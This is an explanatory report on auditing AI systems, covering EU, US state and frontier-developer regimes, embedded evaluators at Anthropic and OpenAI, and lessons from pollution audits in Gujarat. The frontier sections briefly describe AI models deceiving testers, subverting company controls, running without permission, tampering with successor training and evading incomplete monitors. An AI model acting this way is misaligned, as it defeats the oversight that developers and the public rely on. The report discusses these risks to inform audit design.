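Biometric systems include remote identification, sorting people into categories by their physical features, and emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Article 43* lets providers of these systems choose whether to use a notified body if they follow "harmonised" standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support a law. Providers can instead follow the Commission's own "common specifications", where they exist. If a biometric system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator takes the place of the notified body.

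An AI system that helps diagnose cancer would normally be checked against the AI Act by the same notified body that examines it as a medical device. But some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they have followed harmonised standards. The Digital Omnibus, an EU regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms that adding AI to a product doesn't remove this option. To use it, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

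When a notified body is involved, it gets much better access than most auditors. It can examine the training data where relevant, and must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can also get access to the model and its parameters, but only if other methods have failed and it gives its reasons. Annex VII, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider to declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to try several and pick the most lenient.

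### Registration, monitoring and the new dates

Once the bank has assessed the assistant, it signs the declaration and registers the assistant in the EU database. It then has to monitor how the assistant performs, report serious incidents, and repeat the conformity assessment if it substantially modifies the assistant. The Commission has to publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, instead of the binding template it originally planned.

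That is only three months before the first deadline. The high-risk duties were due to start applying to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the duties start applying on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties mainly because the standards and the national authorities that would supervise the system were not ready on time. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

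The law also makes a concession for systems already in use. If the bank launches its assistant in November 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if the bank later makes significant changes to the assistant's design. For a product sold in many copies, putting one unit on the market before the deadline exempts later units of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

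This concession conflicts with what auditors know about drift. If interest rates rise and the assistant starts misjudging applicants, its design hasn't changed, so the bank could keep using it without ever doing a conformity assessment. Retraining it on newer data would be the obvious fix, but the bank might hesitate if it thought this would count as a significant change.

### The standards behind the presumption

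A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities must assume it complies with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't has to justify its own methods. The presumption applies only after the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains. Before citing it, the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

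EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the first standard for the EU AI Act that the Commission has cited. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies that wrote it, adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which concerns the provider's organisation. The requirements for the system itself, from data governance to human oversight, are in a different part of the Act, so a company that sells emotion-recognition software can't use EN 18286 alone to avoid a notified body. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says "This standard changes everything". In July, the standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity were still to come.

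To catch up, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that certain drafts could skip the final vote if the consultation on them went well. Comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This may well be better than having no standards, but a provider could get a presumption of conformity from a text with known faults. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has also questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process is.

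### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act has produced the largest body of legally required algorithm audits by outside firms. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" from their services each year, including risks from the algorithms that recommend content. They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, and pay an independent organisation to audit whether they have met these and other duties.

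The auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will act on the recommendations, or to justify not doing so. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it.

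The first reports came out in late 2024 and included negative conclusions about some duties. These individual conclusions are worth reading before the overall opinion, because failing to publish some required information is a very different problem from running a feed that harms children.

A positive conclusion is harder to interpret. Suppose a video platform finds that its feed leads some teenagers to videos about self-harm, and introduces a filter. One auditor might read the risk assessment, interview the engineers and confirm that the filter is switched on. Another might create 1,000 test accounts registered to 14-year-olds and find that 80 of them still receive such videos within a week, compared with 120 before the filter was introduced. The number has fallen by a third, but the law doesn't specify whether that makes the filter "effective". Gaebler and colleagues list the Digital Services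 Act among laws that require audits, and complain that what it means to audit an AI system "often remains vague".

The Omnibus makes these audits more important. When a large platform or search engine contains an AI system, or is one, regulators are to start with its risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act. Even if the yearly audit is weak, the EU's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act by such systems. It can inspect offices in the EU, appoint independent auditors, and order a company to explain a system and give access to it. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily worldwide turnover.

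### Colorado's shrinking law

Colorado passed one of the first broad American AI laws in May 2024. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but lawmakers delayed it to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect.

Colorado's original AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes and carry out yearly impact assessments. The replacement drops all of these requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The original also offered a defence to companies that found and fixed their own violations while following the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The replacement drops that defence too, so claims that ISO certification provides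 a "safe harbour" in Colorado are out of date.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services, but does not require audits of it. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when they use such technology. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's part in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

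The law would still give an auditor useful material. Companies must keep, for three years, the records needed to show compliance, which may include version numbers and change logs. Developers must also tell companies that use their technology about updates likely to affect its results. This would help with unannounced changes, which make hosted models hard to audit.

The definition of "meaningful human review" is better than most. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the available relevant evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewers at the hypothetical lender couldn't see the documents they needed, so they would probably fail this test.

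Enforcement looks weaker. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, unless it was deliberate or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one extra employee's time. A similar law in New York City achieved little when few people complained and the enforcer did little checking of its own. From January 2028, the attorney general will have to report how many cases the office has brought.

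Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI might postpone the new Colorado law's start date. LawFuel reports that a court has suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and that xAI need not file the request until the state has finished writing its rules. Companies may therefore have to comply in January, before the state can enforce the law.

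### Illinois and Connecticut

Two other states have passed laws on AI in employment that give employers reason to test their systems but do not require an audit. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups. Employers must also tell staff when they use AI for these decisions, but the state has postponed the detailed rules on how to do so.

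Connecticut's law, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, mainly requires notices to applicants and employees. It does not require a bias audit, but courts may consider evidence of testing against bias in discrimination claims, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers can therefore benefit from testing, whereas in Texas they benefit from following a framework. Connecticut's approach seems better to me because a court can examine the test results. However, employers have less reason to present bad results, so the evidence that reaches court will probably favor them.

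### One ISO control against one legal duty

Vendors sometimes suggest that a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate already complies with the AI Act. The standard and the Act both cover logging, so comparing their logging rules is a good way to test this claim.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 control on event logs | AI Act duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| When to log | At stages the organisation chooses, including at least while the system is in use | Automatically, throughout the system's lifetime |
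| What to log | The organisation decides | Events that help to identify risks and major changes, and to monitor the system |
| How long to keep logs | The organisation decides | Normally at least six months |
| Can the organisation leave it out? | Yes, with a reason | No |

Suppose a supplier sells the bank its hiring tool. The tool logs the time, the applicant's number and the score, and the supplier deletes the logs after 30 days. A certification auditor passes the control because logging is on and the supplier follows its own deletion policy. Under the AI Act, 30 days is too short. The logs probably also record too little, because without the version number nobody could tell whether an update had caused a run of strange rejections.

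If the supplier keeps its logs for six months and adds the version number, it may well meet the logging duty. The certificate will have helped, since the supplier already has someone in charge of logs and a procedure to amend. But good logs can't show that the training data represented the applicants or that recruiters could overrule the tool. The supplier still has to do the conformity assessment and register the system. ISO/IEC 42001 gives it no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited that standard. To comply with Article 17, it would need EN 18286 or its own evidence that its quality management system meets the law.

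An auditor can check the logging in an afternoon by choosing an applicant the tool rejected five months ago and asking the supplier which version made the decision.

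## Audits of the companies building the most advanced AI

Most of the audits described so far examine one system with one job, such as scoring loans. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are harder to audit because many of the risks depend on how the company behaves. A criminal might use the model to plan a cyberattack, or a foreign government might steal it. Staff may use a new model inside the company long before customers have access to it. The executives who decide when a model is safe to release also know that a rival may release its own first.

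Suppose a developer has a monitor that checks what AI agents do on its internal systems, and in tests it catches 95 per cent of harmful actions. If the monitor covers only 60 per cent of the agents' work, and harmful actions are spread evenly, the company catches 57 per cent of them. An evaluator given only the monitor would report 95 per cent. An auditor would have to find out where else the agents run, and why nobody connected the monitor there, to arrive at 57 per cent.

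Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because that incident arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also start running somewhere in the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and would benefit from the deeper access it recommends, but its argument seems right, because a test just before release cannot undo what a model did in training months earlier.

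### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing these companies. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous work in which third parties, given deep and secure access to non-public information, verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. For example, if a developer claims that no employee acting alone can copy a model's weights, an auditor would first check whether this is true, and then whether it is enough protection against a foreign intelligence service.

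The proposal covers four kinds of risk:

- People may deliberately misuse the system, for example to carry out cyberattacks.
- The system may behave in ways nobody intended, by pursuing the wrong goal or simply being unreliable.
- Someone may steal or tamper with the model or its users' data.
- Wider use may cause social harms, such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. They concentrate on models whose weights are secret, so most of their proposal does not cover frontier models with openly published weights.

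### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors have access to more information, take less on trust and examine more of the company.

An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. In January, Brundage and colleagues described this level as the best of current practice and recommended it as the baseline for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

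AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors would continuously verify the company's claims and could rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

In the case of the developer with the incomplete monitor, an AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor and accept the company's list of where it runs. An AAL-2 auditor might compare that list with the company's computing records, interview the engineers, and find the missing 40 per cent, but could still overlook it if someone had altered the records. An AAL-4 auditor would need some way to detect the alteration, perhaps by measuring the hardware independently.

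The levels are useful because they require auditors to tell readers which assumptions their conclusions depend on. Like most of the frameworks described earlier, they don't set a passing mark.

Conclusions at any level can go out of date in days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. A finding about the monitor might lapse when the company moves its agents to a new data centre.

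### Obstacles to these audits

Brundage and colleagues admit that standards could turn auditing into a box-ticking exercise or fall behind the technology. There are also too few qualified auditors, and training more of them quickly could lower the quality of their work. Companies need reasons to take part, since audits cost more at each level. If only careful developers pay for audits, careless ones gain an advantage.

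They prefer private auditors under government oversight, because most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. Some of the proposal's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess frontier developers, so they are partly arguing for their own line of work. (Not every contributor endorses every claim in it.)

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries, more basically, that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Developers don't make structured claims about risk that somebody could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that test.

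This is a strong objection to an overall verdict such as "this model will not try to escape human control". It is weaker against audits of narrower claims that auditors can already check, such as whether a monitor covers every agent or whether the safety team had a chance to object before a release. Cotra would rather developers publish the evidence itself, so that the field can work out its standards publicly. Auditors who see confidential evidence and publish only their conclusions don't help much with that.

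### Internal audit at an AI developer

A developer could also create an internal audit function that reports to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out four choices the developer would have to make: what to audit, whom to employ, how often to audit, and what the auditors may see.

For the first, they distinguish between audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance:

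| What the auditors examine | A question they might ask | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do its safeguards still work when someone attacks them? | Quickly | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Could an employee copy the weights unnoticed? | Less quickly | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Can the safety committee stop a release? | Slowly | Low | Low |
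| All three together | Would the company notice a dangerous ability and act on it? | Slowly | High | Medium |

Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they do not protect against theft of the weights. Gomez and colleagues based their ratings on argument and earlier research rather than on trials at a developer. The low rating for governance may be optimistic, since a committee's written powers can stay the same for years while the pressure to approve releases grows.

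An audit team made up of employees keeps secrets inside the company but may struggle to be independent. An outside firm looks more independent, but hiring one exposes sensitive details to more outsiders. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed model, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. Only a few people would see the most sensitive material, such as the code that protects the model's weights, and the specialists could do much of the other work.

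By one estimate, developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so annual audits would miss about three releases in between. It makes sense to review governance once a year, test safeguards at each release, and monitor access to the model weights continuously.

What auditors can find depends most on what they can access. Suppose a developer's policy requires the safety committee to approve every model before staff use it. The auditors read the policy and the latest model's signed approval, dated Thursday. Interviews suggest that everyone followed the procedure. Only from the server logs do the auditors learn that 300 engineers had been using the model since Monday. An audit team with access only to policies and reports would have found no violation.

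An internal auditor is well placed to find this kind of problem, but any response depends on the board. Gomez and colleagues note an earlier warning that real independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. Reporting to the board achieves little if the board wants the release as badly as the chief executive does.

In December 2025, developers were buying outside tests of particular abilities and held security certificates such as ISO and SOC 2. There was little evidence that anyone was checking governance across a whole company, or whether developers followed their own published safety frameworks. Outside access has since improved considerably, at least at two companies.

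### METR's access at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator, what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Boero stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

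Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about safety would help malicious users or competitors, so the company wants evaluators to examine it in private and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but it gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The announcement acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

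Outside auditors are useful because they can examine a developer's private data and publicly disagree with its conclusions. METR did this with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which discussed the danger that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can control it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

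For that review, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to its findings. This is a valuable protection because readers can at least learn when evidence is missing. But nearly all the evidence in a report like this is non-public, so a company with the right to redact it may not need a veto.

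### A dispute over redactions

METR reported on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, although METR considers that estimate very uncertain. The report was redacted, and a committee of the British Parliament has asked Anthropic for the full version.

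Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to release the missing information. In White's letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), the company argues that the information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. It accepts that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

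The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. In his letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), he asks for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepts that there is a case for not publishing the material, but argues that this is no reason to withhold it from a committee that has to judge the risks to the country.

Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic objects to competitors learning its secrets, and a confidential copy would address most of that concern, though committees can leak. Brundage and colleagues also want full reports to go to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, with a redacted version for the public. Without such an arrangement, everyone else has to trust METR's judgement about evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

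### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-level access as well. In November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

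Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its assessors' terms of access are "not comparable" to an employee's. They get six weeks on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests, safety documents and many transcripts of earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

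Transluce also cannot publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because the company's use of models internally before release is one of the main reasons to have assessors there. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers in a third of cases, it could not include that finding in the public report, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see it in the complete version.

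Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

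The third claim depends on the fourth, because Apollo's staff might miss attempts in the internal runs they sample if models could subvert controls without any sign of it in their reasoning. As with AIUC-1's tests, finding no attempts in the sample also would not rule out some in other runs.

Apollo's staff may talk to OpenAI employees, but they can publish what they learn from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If an engineer told them that managers had skipped a safety test, for example, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

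| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company's models and safety practices | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | The same, though OpenAI can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable |
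| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | The same, and nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Publishes what it learns as the work goes on, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's project is more like technical help than an audit, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. The other three are more like audits, but only METR's work at Anthropic closely resembles the company-wide examination that AAL-2 calls for. Transluce's six-week review of one set of tests is probably nearer to AAL-1, despite its unusual access to internal material.

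*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It makes less sense for a finding such as "the company released the model before finishing its tests", which nobody can fix afterwards and the public has good reason to hear about promptly.

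### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists its four layers: safety controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits, and board oversight. The signatories called the accord "morally binding", and federal legislation may follow.

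The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. Stan gives the dates that the White House then published:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical controls |
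| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The list leaves out nearly everything that would make the audits comparable, including common criteria, minimum access, a duty to publish and a deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company sets its own internal standards, so one could promise to monitor all its agents, another only those that handle customer data, and both could receive a good report. For the board committee, the companies have promised only to "aim" for a meeting.

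OpenAI already presents its November pilots as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If so, a company can satisfy the accord with a few short projects whose scope it negotiated itself. It is also unclear what "hire" means here, since Transluce is accepting payment from OpenAI only for the costs of computing, equipment and workspace.

The accord still improves on what came before. All six companies now have a public deadline that journalists can check, and a company that agreed to independent audits will find it awkward to argue later that no outsider could do one safely. But a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

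### The EU code of practice

The EU goes further than the accord. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it has to show the authorities that it complies with the Act by other means. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on these models.

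Commitment 8 of the code deals with responsibility inside the company. Gomez and colleagues explain that a signatory must decide and document who checks whether it manages systemic risk adequately, and must have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body. An internal audit team would be an obvious choice, but the code lets the company decide how to organise the work.

The code also expects independent outsiders to evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce. An auditor should ask when the search began and what terms the developer offered, because few good evaluators will accept a week's work with no right to publish.

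These evaluations test models, so they might not reveal that a company had ignored its safety committee. Meta signed the White House accord but announced in 2025 that it would not sign the EU code.

### The California and New York laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks and the measures meant to reduce them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how involved outside evaluators were.

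The law does not require an audit. An earlier Californian bill would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under the present law, companies must follow the frameworks they publish, so an auditor can use those frameworks as criteria. If a framework promises that outsiders will test whether each major model can help with biological weapons, an auditor can ask for the contract and the results. A company that promises less can therefore pass an audit more easily.

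The law also covers a company's internal use of its own AI, which most product rules do not. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developers write these summaries themselves, so the company with the incomplete monitor might report that the monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions.

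New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but it doesn't require an independent audit either.

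## Independence, competence and quality of auditors

The developers that signed the White House accord can choose and pay their own auditors and negotiate what those auditors may examine. Most of the companies discussed in earlier sections do the same. This arrangement can produce a misleading audit even if the auditor is honest and follows every step of a framework.

Suppose a bank's tool for screening job applicants is a borderline case, and any competent auditor would have a 30 per cent chance of passing it, depending on how they read the criteria. If the bank asks five auditors for a preliminary view, the chance that at least one would pass the tool is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent. The bank can then hire an auditor who would pass the tool, without any of the five having lied.

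The bank can also narrow the scope. For example, it could ask for an audit of the tool's scores but not of how recruiters use them, then advertise its "independently audited hiring". Or it can choose the data. If the women's impact ratio was 0.74, 0.77, 0.83 and 0.76 in the last four quarters, an audit of the third quarter alone would put the tool above the four-fifths threshold.

It is harder to spot when an auditor also sells advice to the company it audits, because the audit report may not mention it. If a firm earned $400,000 for designing a bank's controls and charges $50,000 to audit them, reporting a serious problem would mean criticising its own work and putting the larger contract at risk.

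### Audit washing

*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Goodman and Trehu for the German Marshall Fund, describes "audit washing", the use of weak or ill-defined audits to hide problematic or illegal practices. They argue that audits won't make companies accountable while the word "audit" remains ambiguous and the standards inadequate. According to a summary of their report in HCLTech's *AI audit washing*, a bad audit is at best meaningless, and at worst it deflects attention from harm or even excuses it. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend it, because customers who read "independently audited" may stop asking questions.

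In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) warn that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing". They think external auditing is better, but only if there are credible standards, and they doubt the industry can write these for itself.

The accounting scholar Michael Power described a more basic problem, which he called the "regress of mistrust". Lam and colleagues apply it to AI. A job applicant who doesn't trust a bank's hiring tool gets an auditor's report, but then she has to trust the auditor. If an accreditation body vouches for the auditor, she has to trust that body, and so on. Each layer adds paperwork, possibly without anyone examining the hiring tool again.

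Lam and colleagues partly blame secrecy. Most AI auditors publish neither their results nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients, so outsiders cannot measure whether the audits work. Publication would help, but a published report can still be false. A more direct way to avoid an endless chain of auditors checking auditors is for somebody else to repeat some of the auditor's measurements and compare the results.

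### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India, provides the strongest experimental evidence on how to make auditors honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that already looked strict on paper. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire certified auditors, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports.

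An audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out at a typical textile plant, but plants paid about 24,000, so some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never taken.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
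- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these "back-checks". The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

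Near the end of the study, the colleges repeated measurements at some plants under the old rules without warning the auditors, and found that auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, but the standard audits caught only 7 per cent. Auditors under the old rules reported 73 per cent of their particulate readings as just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it.

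The new rules cut false passes by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones. This is good evidence that the incentives, rather than differences between firms, caused the improvement.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 per cent. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70 per cent of the time when a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant was only slightly over.

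Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors and back-checkers might eventually start colluding. J-PAL reports that Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state in 2015.

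### Would the same rules work for AI?

AI auditors face the same temptation to please the client who might hire them again. Other parts of the trial carry over less well.

Pollution readings can be compared with a legal limit, but AI audits often lack an agreed limit, as Upstart and its auditor discovered. A back-checker could therefore disagree with an auditor without either being dishonest. A vendor might also update an AI model between the audit and the back-check, which in Gujarat typically took place ten days later, so the back-checker would need access to a saved copy of the version the auditor tested.

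Random assignment requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model. These organisations also need time to learn how a developer works. For similar cases in finance, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

In Gujarat, truthful audits reduced pollution because the regulator punished the worst offenders. New York's hiring law has no pass mark, so even an honest bias audit might change nothing. Around 30 per cent of the Gujarat plants filed no audit report in a given year, for reasons that included closure and disputes over whether the rules applied to them. Duflo and colleagues suspect that, under the old rules, the plants that did not file included some that were especially dirty. This resembles the null compliance that researchers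 found in New York.

I think random rechecks would suit audits of hiring tools best, because the arithmetic is standard and someone else can redo it from the same records. If a city rechecked each audit with a probability of 20 per cent, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have an 89 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked. For frontier models, a second evaluator could still rerun a sample of the first one's tests, even if neither was assigned at random.

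### The accounting profession's model

Financial auditors already work under many of the safeguards that AI auditing lacks. Professional standards require them to be independent and to gather enough evidence to support their opinions. Other accountants review their work, state boards can discipline them, and people who rely on a negligent opinion can sometimes sue. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on financial auditing to argue for compulsory AI audits by professional auditors, with established standards and government oversight.

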